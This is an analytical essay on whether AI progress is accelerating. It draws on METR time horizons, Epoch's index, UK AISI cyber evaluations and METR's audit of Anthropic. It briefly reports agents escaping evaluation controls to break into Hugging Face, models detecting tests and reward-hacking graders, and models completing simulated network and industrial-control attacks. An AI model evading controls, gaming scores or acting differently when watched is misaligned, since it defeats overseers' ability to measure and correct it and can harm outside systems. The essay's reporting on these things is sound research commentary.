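# The accelerating pace of AI development and the lack of plans for integrating it into society

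## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do work people do by thinking, such as writing, programming, reading a medical scan or planning a series of steps. Most of the current debate is about general-purpose models, which learn from very large collections of text, images and code and have thousands of uses. Many researchers, officials and company heads now say that these models are improving faster and faster, and that governments, schools, courts and firms have no adequate plan for living with them.

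The most authoritative version comes from a panel of 40 scientists and other experts that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published in July, warns that AI capabilities are "advancing faster than the ability to measure or govern them". It also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which officials need evidence to decide well, but by the time the evidence exists it may be too late. The panel's members serve in a personal capacity, and the text is a broad consensus among them, not the position of the UN or of any government. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, went a little further in the United Nations (2026) press release, saying that capabilities are outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt.

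Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft and until recently an optimist about AI, told Reuters in September 2026 that no government is ready for the changes AI will bring (*Governments worldwide are way behind on AI, says Bill Gates*, The Straits Times, 2026). He had made a similar complaint about governments and society at large in an August memo, which Axios covered in *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026). Benjamin Rosman, an AI researcher who also talks with government and industry in South Africa, asked in Daily Maverick in November 2026 why so many plans seem to assume they have decades to spare, when it takes years just to build the capacity to evaluate these systems.

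Gates and Rosman are giving informed opinions, and neither surveyed governments. The panel reviewed a large literature but often found the evidence thin.

### The argument in four premises

Set out in full, the claim is an argument with four premises:

1. The capability of AI systems is speeding up, where capability means what a model can do under test, whether or not anyone uses it for that.
2. Institutions adapt more slowly than this, and they lack plans for catching up.
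3. The gap between the two causes harm that people could have avoided.
4. A slower pace of AI progress, a better plan, or both would narrow the gap.

Each of the four premises can be false while the other three are true, so accepting or rejecting them all together, as people tend to do, is a mistake.

One idea behind the claim is that AI capability is improving at an increasing rate. A car at a steady 150 kilometres an hour is fast but not accelerating, and AI progress might be like that. The United Nations panel writes that improvement "has not slowed down and is potentially accelerating", and elsewhere that it is accelerating in some areas. If the pace turned out to be steady, the argument would be weaker but would still hold, because a gap widens whenever one side moves faster than the other. Acceleration would leave less time to prepare, and an official who works out a deadline from the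 pace of the last five years will miss it if the pace has since doubled.

The premise about institutions combines two separate complaints, that they are slow and that they have no plan, but a slow institution can still have a plan. The panel's own findings also cast doubt on the claim that nobody has one. It counts over 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to company codes of ethics, and concludes that most of the instruments the world needs already exist and that the open question is how to apply them. Yet it also finds that these instruments are fragmented, that most belong to companies, and that hardly anyone measures whether they work. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. A more defensible claim is that many governance instruments exist but very little is known about which ones work.

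A gap may cause no avoidable harm if nobody uses the new capability or if existing law already covers it. Some harm would also occur however well institutions had prepared. Harm clearly exists. By one estimate the panel cites, people have turned images of some 1.2 million children in 11 countries into sexual deepfakes (realistic fakes made with AI). It is harder to know whether faster government action would have prevented much of this harm. The panel offers one relevant comparison. American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI have seen a relative fall in employment of roughly 15%, while Danish data show effects close to zero. The panel takes this difference as evidence that the same technology has different results under different institutions. The comparison is suggestive at best, because Denmark and the United States differ in many ways and the American figure covers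 a single age group.

A pause in AI development can also fail as a remedy. In April 2023, soon after an open letter had started a public debate about a pause, Gates said that one would not "solve the challenges" and that he could not easily see how it would work globally (Reuters, *Bill Gates says calls to pause AI won't 'solve challenges'*, 2023). Someone could hold that view and still agree with everything Gates now says about unprepared governments. A pause only gives governments time, and a ministry that does nothing with the extra six months is no better prepared when development resumes. Governments can also plan without slowing development, so pausing and planning need separate arguments.

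### Making a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, whether or not it has been released. Few organisations can afford to build one. The panel reports that American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13, and that private firms produced 91% of the total.

The work starts with pretraining. A model at this point is a huge array of adjustable numbers, called weights. Software feeds it text, has it predict the next token (a fragment of text usually shorter than a word), compares the prediction with the real text, and adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. Repeating this across an enormous body of writing produces a model that has picked up grammar, style, patterns of reasoning and a great many facts. Models learn to write fluently more easily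 than they learn to be accurate. If you change the name in a true sentence about someone, the sentence still reads well but may be false.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, which resembles practice. The model attempts tasks, something scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from human raters or from a program that checks, for example, whether code runs. The panel notes that developers increasingly rely on automatic feedback and machine-generated training data because good human-labelled data are running short. Developers also let models use more computation on each answer, which has led to so-called reasoning models.

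The developer then tests how useful and how dangerous the model is, and sometimes lets outsiders test it too. Leading developers have set risk thresholds above which they restrict a model's release, but they set these thresholds themselves, and no standard evaluation or outside check supports them. Meanwhile, the company's staff may already be using the model, including to help build the next one.

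Release comes last. A company may open a model to everyone, sell access to chosen customers, or withhold it. It may also publish the weights for anyone to download, which it cannot undo. In 2026, Anthropic, one of the leading American developers, judged its cybersecurity model Mythos too dangerous for general release but published 245 pages on what the model could do, according to TechTarget's *What seeing AI as normal technology means for IT leaders*.

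In practice these stages overlap, and testing goes on throughout. The order still matters for the argument because legislators and the public usually encounter a model late in the process, and the most capable model at any moment may be one that few outsiders have seen. Harm can also occur before release. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation got around their controls and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rosman, who recounts the case in Daily Maverick, says that this was an unusual test with reduced safeguards and urges care in extrapolating from it.

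### How researchers measure progress

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for general-purpose models. According to the United Nations panel, the top score on it rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. Benchmarks have known faults. If the answers were in the training data, a model may simply reproduce them. Once every leading model scores close to 100%, the scores no longer show which model is better. Some models can also now detect when they are being tested, so they may behave differently when they are not.

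Agents make measurement even harder. The panel defines an AI agent as a system that can plan and act on its own towards a goal, using whatever tools it has. While a chatbot drafts an email for a person to decide whether to send, an agent can look up the address, send the email, read the reply and book the meeting. To test an agent, researchers have to build a working environment for it to act in, which takes far more work than writing a quiz.

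Three organisations supply most of the measurements that matter for this debate. METR, an independent research organisation, is known for measuring models' time horizons. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives a model the same tasks, and estimates how long a task (in human working time) the model can complete half the time. Epoch AI, another research organisation, combines roughly 40 benchmarks into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which makes it possible to compare models that were not tested on the same benchmarks. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government, tests frontier models, some of them before release, and pays particular attention to dangerous abilities such as hacking. The time horizon and the index both measure capability, but not whether organisations such as hospitals or tax offices use the models.

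### Three speeds

Discussions of the pace of AI often confuse three different speeds. The speed of capability is how quickly models improve on tests. The speed of diffusion is how quickly firms, agencies and households start using the technology. The speed of institutional response is how quickly laws, courts, schools and public bodies adapt to it.

A model might, for example, read the payslips, tenancy agreement and medical letters in a claimant's file and draft a correct housing benefit decision within a minute. Such a tool could help families who are overwhelmed by applications for aid, which Gates counts among the real benefits of AI, according to Fortune (2026). The capability arrives when the model passes a fair test, and diffusion begins when caseworkers start using it, perhaps on their personal accounts and without telling anyone.

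The agency may not be able to rely on the model lawfully until much later. Suppose the statute requires an official to decide each claim and give reasons that the claimant can challenge. Someone then has to settle whether a draft that an official approves with one click is still the official's decision. The agency also needs legal authority to pass medical records to a supplier, and it has to check the model's errors on its own claimants, who may be very different from the cases in the benchmark. The appeal tribunal needs a way to find out how the draft was produced. If any of this requires new legislation, the process can easily take years, and by then the supplier will have replaced the model several times, with different errors each time.

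Institutional delay is not always a failure. Some of it is waste, but some of it protects claimants, and an agency that skips those protections will turn people down unlawfully.

The three speeds also interact. The United Nations panel cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. If our agency needs two years to change its rules, the length of those tasks will grow about elevenfold in that time if it doubles every seven months, and 64-fold if it doubles every four. These figures are for software tasks, not benefits decisions, so they are not a forecast for housing offices. But they show how much a two-year plan depends on the doubling time, which researchers know only roughly.

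Diffusion also deserves its own column because people can take up a tool quickly while organisations adapt to it slowly. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, but rebuilding an organisation around a tool takes much longer than opening an account. The panel recalls that electricity reached factories decades before productivity clearly rose, because owners first had to redesign the factories around electric motors. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in February 2026 that the spread of AI into the economy felt "surprisingly slow" compared with what is possible, as reported in The Indian Express' *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much*. One can consistently think that models are improving at great speed and that most organisations have barely changed.

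### Two kinds of dissent

Some critics think that slow adoption will give society the time it needs. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out this position in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor, a point they repeat in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread slowly and uncertainly, as earlier technologies did, and they hold that benefits and risks arise when people deploy a system, not when a company develops it. Lee Vinsel called the actual adoption of generative AI "boring even" in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, published in the newsletter How to Think About Technology in November 2026.

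If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the gap that matters is between institutions and the actual use of AI, which is much narrower than the gap between institutions and the best benchmark score. I find this persuasive for tax offices and hospitals, but less so for uses that need no organisation's permission. The United Nations panel reports that at least 24% of American adults have turned to chatbots for therapy or companionship, a use that has run well ahead of the evidence on its safety. The Hugging Face break-in is also a problem for their view. They could reply that running agents where they can reach other people's computers already counts as deployment. But then deployment can begin inside the developer's own company, where none of the usual obstacles to adoption apply.

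Other critics may grant that progress is fast and institutions are unready, but still think that slowing down is the larger danger. One version of this argument is about China. President Trump has written that China is the only one happy about fears of AI going rogue, and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said in September 2026 that the United States would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium. Qi (2026) reports Johnson's remark, citing Reuters, in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

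Another version is about market power. The heads of several leading companies, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, now say they support a slower pace, and smaller firms suspect that this would benefit the leaders. David Bellamy, a research scientist at the Institute of Foundation Models, which the United Arab Emirates backs, estimates that his institute's model is about six months behind the best. In NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), he argues that under an industry-wide freeze, whoever had the strongest model when it began would dominate the market. The worry is reasonable for a slowdown that holds every company in its current position, but it applies much less to a rule that binds only the leading companies.

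The two camps are allies, but they disagree about how quickly new AI capability turns into economic or military power. Anyone who thinks a few months' lead over China will decide a great deal is assuming that this happens quickly, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to be slow.

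## Acceleration: telling speeding up from fast progress

The first premise of the argument is that AI progress is speeding up, but people often defend it with evidence that shows only that progress is fast. Suppose the longest task a model can complete doubles every six months, from one hour to two, then four, then eight. The gains grow from one hour in the first step to four in the last, but the doubling time stays at six months. This is steady exponential growth, and it becomes acceleration only if the doubling time falls, say to four months.

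Researchers usually plot such data on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor. Steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. A shorter doubling time makes the line steeper, and acceleration makes it bend upwards. A steep straight line is therefore evidence of fast progress but against acceleration over the period it covers.

A short formula gives the doubling time between two measurements:

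doubling time = time elapsed ÷ log₂(later value ÷ earlier value)

In METR's January 2026 estimates, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February 2025, had a time horizon of 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, had one of 320 minutes. The horizon therefore grew by a factor of 5.33, or about 2.4 doublings, in 273 days. That is one doubling every 113 days.

Two points can never show acceleration, because a straight line passes through any two. Both estimates are also uncertain, with METR's interval running from 32 to 106 minutes for the older model and from 170 to 729 minutes for the newer one. Pairing the extremes gives a doubling time of anywhere from 60 to 400 days, but this overstates the uncertainty because METR gave both models the same tasks, and a badly timed task tends to distort both scores in the same direction. Even so, a single release is weak evidence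 about the pace of AI.

### How METR builds a time horizon

METR starts by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks from its collection as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If METR has no successful time for a task, a researcher usually estimates its length. The Time Horizon 1.1 collection, introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks that take a person from about a second to more than 20 hours.

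METR then has each model attempt each task several times, records every attempt as a pass or a fail, and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's length in human time. METR's software fits the other two numbers, h and β, to each model's passes and failures. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

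Opus 4.5 illustrates a gentle slope. METR first put its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two figures imply a β of about 0.58. On that curve, the model would still have a 40% chance of completing a task twice as long as its 50% horizon, but would fail a half-hour task about one time in five.

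The hours in a time horizon measure how hard a task is for a person. They are easy to misread as the length of time a model can work alone, a mistake that one of the method's main authors corrected in a January note published by METR (2026). Models that succeed usually finish several times faster than a person would. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks come with little background, so their lengths resemble what a new hire or a freelancer would need. Someone who already knew the code might finish much sooner.

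### METR's doubling times

Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in a METR paper in March 2025. They found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and added that the trend might have sped up in 2024. A straight line on the logarithmic chart still fitted the data well, and much better than a hyperbolic curve. In January 2026, METR (2026) published a revision that re-estimated 14 models on more and longer tasks, and the results gave much more support to the suspected speed-up.

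| Models since | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Yearly growth at the 1.1 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 7-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The brackets show METR's confidence intervals, which it gave for only some figures. METR kept its old estimates for models from before 2023.

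The doubling time roughly halves as the starting year moves from 2019 to 2024, as we would expect if progress were accelerating. If anything, the table understates the change. The 196-day figure since 2019 includes the fast recent years, so the doubling time in the early years alone must have been longer.

However, some of the evidence came from changing the tasks. With the original collection, the interval for models since 2023 overlaps heavily with the interval for the whole period. With the new collection, the first interval falls just below the second. The new tasks cut the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5, a newer model, by 55%, which makes the trend line steeper. METR considers the new tasks an improvement, but says they probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty and so measure a slightly different trend.

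In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting software, which had penalised large values of β. This had made every curve slightly too flat and inflated the 50% horizons of the strongest models. The correction lowered those horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026). According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 14.5 hours to 12, and METR's current doubling time since 2023 is 129 days, with an interval of 104 to 158. The correction had little effect on the trend, because a 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or six weeks of progress at that pace.

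METR published its newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. In the full title, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update adds tasks far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays coverage by MIT Technology Review. Hamza Faisal (2026), citing The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or 110 days. These figures are second-hand and have no starting year, so they cannot simply go into the table as a new row.

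### Epoch's index

METR's tasks are mostly programming. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) draws on a wider set of tests but, unlike METR, has to compare models across benchmarks that differ in difficulty, when few models have taken all of them. This is like comparing two students who scored 90% and 40% on different exams. You can't tell from their marks alone who is the better student, but if enough other students sat both exams, you can use their results to work out which exam was harder and put everybody on one scale.

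Item response theory, a branch of statistics that grew up around exams, does this systematically. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, a report from April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) sets out the arithmetic for a mathematics index that it built on the same scale as the ECI:

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Software estimates all of these together from the full table of results. Ability has no natural unit, so Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

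The index's unit is arbitrary, so whether progress looks steady or accelerating depends on the scale. Stretching the top of the index could turn a straight line into a rising curve. But there is some reason to take the scale seriously. Ramez Naam's sceptical November 2026 essay, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, repeats a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. If that holds, a straight line on the index means a constant doubling time on METR's chart.

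Epoch's report tested directly for acceleration in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, the mathematics index, and an index made from a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML V2. It fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It then checked how well each curve, fitted only to earlier models, predicted the scores of later ones. This is a fairer test than comparing how well the curves fit existing data, because a flexible curve can always fit old data closely.

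On the ECI, the METR horizon and the mathematics index, the best predictor was not a single straight line but a pair, one for non-reasoning models and one for the reasoning models that appeared in 2024. The reasoning models started higher, and their scores rose two to three times as fast.

Two straight lines describe progress that sped up once and then continued steadily at the new rate. A curve that keeps getting steeper would mean that progress is still accelerating, which would be far more alarming. Epoch found that several such curves predicted individual measures almost as well as the two lines did, so it could not determine a precise rate of growth. Its data are strong evidence that something sped up in 2024, but they don't show whether the acceleration stopped there.

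WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers have not trained models for these conditions. The benchmark also had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, which makes acceleration hard to detect. Even so, the exception fits a pattern in which the measures that accelerated are mostly about programming and mathematics. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as it can in those fields.

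METR's November update asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results. Weak scores today don't rule out rapid improvement, but it will take several rounds of such tests to establish a trend in models' judgement.

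### The hacking series

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures time horizons for hacking tasks, such as reverse engineering and attacks on websites, at 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that these horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin. AISI says in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that it is unclear whether the two models mark a new, faster trend.

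AISI's estimate fell from eight months to 4.7, but the underlying pace may have changed by much less. The trend line is short and depends on a few leading models, so each new one can shift it substantially. The tests have also become too easy. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that both new models passed nearly all of the longest tasks, even though AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep its results comparable. Without the limit, they would pass so many that AISI could not calculate a horizon.

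AISI also runs longer exercises in simulated company networks. Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in three. Mythos Preview was also the first model to break into a simulated industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Results like these are more informative to a security officer than a time horizon, though they don't provide a doubling time.

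The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate study by the firm Lyptus Research, which used METR's method with 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. The study found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. METR, AISI and Lyptus all report shorter doubling times than they or others found for earlier periods. Their results are not fully independent, since they test many of the same models in much the same way, but a quirk in one organisation's tasks can hardly explain all three.

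Lyptus also found that a model's time horizon depends heavily on its token budget. GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours when its budget increased from two million tokens to ten million. At Lyptus's doubling time, that gain equals ten months of progress. Anyone who compares an older test with a newer one that allows more tokens could easily mistake the effect of the larger budget for an improvement in the model.

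### How much error the trend can absorb

METR's figures for the strongest models rest on very few tasks. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR has human timings for only five of them. *How to game the METR plot* makes a similar complaint about 2025, when the leading models' horizons rose through the one-to-four-hour range, where METR had only 14 tasks. Small changes to the task list can therefore change the estimates a lot. When METR left out the roughly 15% of its tasks that are public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from a handful of AI research tasks on which the model did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.

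The human times are noisy too. METR thinks 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. Because of this noise, the tasks rated longest are probably shorter than their ratings. Correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, although METR cannot rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

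A model's 50% horizon can also fall even when its results improve, because of how the curve is fitted. Opus 4.6 fails some very short tasks that it ought to pass. When METR edited the record so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The curve no longer had to stay flat to account for failures on easy tasks, so it dropped faster on long tasks.

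Errors of this size matter a lot for one model but little for the long trend. Even the 40% cut from removing the public tasks is only about three-quarters of a doubling, or three months of progress. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 with a horizon of under four minutes, and Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. An error of three months hardly affects the slope over that period, but it could easily create or erase a claimed acceleration over half a year. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* makes the same point with an older pair of models. The intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although the models came out 15 months apart and the later one was plainly better.

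Saturation, when the best models pass nearly everything on a benchmark, is harder to correct for. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February acknowledges that the January collection was close to that point within weeks. When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The chart can't show acceleration or slowdown past such a ceiling, so it was of little use for judging the pace from the spring until the longer tasks arrived in November.

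Models also sometimes satisfy the scoring program without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. METR uses software and human reviewers to find suspicious runs, then rescores them. On tasks longer than eight hours, the reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had counted as successes, according to Metavert. If newer models do this more often, or in ways that are harder to detect, the trend will steepen without any gain in skill. Strict reviewing could produce the opposite error by failing runs in which a model found an odd but legitimate shortcut.

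### Did 2026 bring a further acceleration?

The dispute began with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, two months after Opus 4.6. Soon afterwards, Benjamin Todd examined the evidence in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* On Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI, the model represented about six months of progress in two, but outside estimates on Epoch's scale put it on the existing trend. A reader pointed out under Todd's post that outsiders had converted Anthropic's own scores to Epoch's scale, so the two results were not independent measurements.

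Todd considered four explanations for the jump. It might be a fluke, or a laggard catching up. Anthropic might have trained an unusually large model, which would fit with Mythos costing about five times as much to use. The model might have learned general skills of planning and correcting its own errors, which would help with tasks of any length. Or AI might already be making Anthropic's researchers much faster. He found the fluke and the large model most plausible. A company can bring forward one big increase in size but cannot do so every two months, so later models should gradually return to the earlier trend.

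*METR Time Horizons* applies similar reasoning to the whole period since 2024. Developers could increase their spending on reinforcement learning very quickly while it was a small part of their computing budgets. Once it is a large part, it can grow only as fast as the budgets, so progress should slow in 2026 or 2027. The November doubling time of 3.6 months shows no slowdown so far.

Todd also said that if METR measured an 80% horizon of six hours for Mythos, he would count that as six months of progress in two. Naam reads the figure off METR's chart as four hours, which falls short but is still two doublings above the one hour Todd gives for Opus 4.6. That would be a striking jump for two months if the numbers were solid. But METR's own analysis found that reasonable changes to the curve can double a recent model's 80% horizon, so the result is weak evidence either way.

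Naam mainly objects that the charts don't describe real work. OpenAI and Google have published data on how often AI agents succeed at internal research tasks. He calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after a generous adjustment for vague or impossible requests, and nine minutes at Google. The horizons predicted from ECI scores are 33 and 41 times as long. He adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implies, so the gap is widening.

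The size of the gap doesn't bear on acceleration, because a measure that is always 33 times too high still has the right doubling time. Naam's claim about slow growth is relevant, and OpenAI's own numbers give mixed evidence on it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that from March to October agents' success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's kind of curve to those four figures gives a 50% horizon that rises from a little under an hour to a little over two hours, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon barely moves, from roughly 13 minutes to 16.

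This calculation is crude because it treats each range of lengths as a single point, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data. Researchers probably also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. But the calculation suggests how both sides could be right about the same company. Agents are getting better at long tasks almost as fast as METR's chart implies, but they still fail too many short ones. An employer who needs reliable work will therefore see much less progress than the headline figure suggests.

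Those who believe in a new acceleration reply that the public sees only part of the frontier. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has long warned about AI risk, grants in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that released models alone fit a single step at Mythos with no other change of pace. He argues that unreleased models don't fit this pattern, and cites METR's audit of Anthropic, which found internal scores rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* also reports this finding. Naam answers that much of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with its rivals, which can happen without the frontier as a whole speeding up.

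Released models allow a rough check. If the pace had doubled early in 2026, horizons would be doubling about every two months instead of every four. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February, so by September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the horizon would have grown to more than 130 hours. Astra's reported horizon is about a working week, or 40 hours. Going from 12 hours to 40 in seven months takes 1.7 doublings, or one every four months. METR changed its tasks in between, and "about a week" is a loose figure, but the true horizon would have to be about three times higher to fit a doubled pace.

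The public record therefore supports the view that AI has progressed faster since 2024, at least on work that a program can check, and that this pace has continued through 2026. The evidence for further acceleration this year comes mostly from models that the public cannot test.

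## Self-acceleration: AI speeding up AI research

If Anthropic's unreleased models are improving faster than its older ones did, one possible reason is that AI now helps build them. AI research consists largely of writing code and running experiments, and current models are good at both. A better model might therefore help its developer finish the next one sooner, and that model would be even more helpful in building its successor. People call this loop recursive self-improvement, but the term covers very different divisions of labour between people and machines.

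Today AI mostly assists researchers. For example, a researcher thinks of a new way to filter training data, asks a model to write the code, reads the results and decides what to try next. AI leads a project when the researcher hands over the question and the model chooses the experiments, runs them and reports back under human supervision. In full recursive self-improvement, an AI system would design and train its successor with no human involved. Research speeds up in all three cases, but as long as people take part, the pace of some of the work still depends on how fast they can do it.

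OpenAI said on 6 September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI based the claim on its own measurements, and a person still had to step in on more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. According to The Indian Express, the company next aims to build, by March 2028, an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment.

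Anthropic's R&D Automation Index tracks the share of the company's AI research and development that its model Claude "leads", always under human supervision. Anthropic's own models rated that share at under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, extrapolates that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. Six months of data is a weak basis for this forecast. Staff presumably hand over the easiest projects first, so the rise from 1% to 26% may be a poor guide to automating the last 26%.

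In an outside test published in July 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 two unpublished research questions from papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all of the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. Two cases can't establish a success rate, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. Still, the result is consistent with METR's November finding that models' designs for new AI tests were not useful. In both studies, the models could carry out research but had trouble judging what was worth doing.

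### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and studied records of benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

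Anthropic also gave METR estimates of its progress in pretraining and reinforcement learning, and access to two researchers who specialise in measuring this kind of acceleration. It withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR was therefore mostly analysing Anthropic's measurements rather than making its own.

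METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate is a judgement based on everything METR saw. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report some disagreement within the team.

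The main published measurement behind the judgement uses Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The company's scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval covers statistical noise under one method of analysis. When METR varied the method, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and at 1.1 there would be hardly any acceleration to explain. Including models from all developers gave 1.4.

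METR offers two possible explanations for the gap between 1.4 and 1.9. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, making the old pace look too slow and the new one too fast by comparison. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case their scores are a poor guide and 1.4 is the less trustworthy number. The claim that AI as a whole is speeding up depends heavily on which explanation is right. If the first is, some of Anthropic's apparent acceleration comes from an error in its baseline. For example, if the old pace was 20% faster than estimated, 1.9 falls to about 1.6.

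Like most of the evidence on acceleration, the index consists of tasks that a program or a language model can grade. METR says the index's link to broader real-world ability is uncertain. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated.

### Why unreleased models change the estimate

Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 in its technical documentation for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR says its figure is higher because it also counted new models that Anthropic had not released. Three of these, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October.

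A change from 1.7 to 1.9 looks minor, but these models also help show what kind of change took place. Suppose an index had been rising by one point a month until October 2025. The pace may then have doubled to two points a month, or it may have stayed the same apart from a one-off jump of six points with Mythos Preview in April. Either way, the index would have risen 12 points by April, so models released up to then could not be used to distinguish the two possibilities. By October 2026, a doubled pace would have added 24 points, while a steady pace with a single jump would have added only 18. Models that finished training over the summer and autumn can therefore show which happened.

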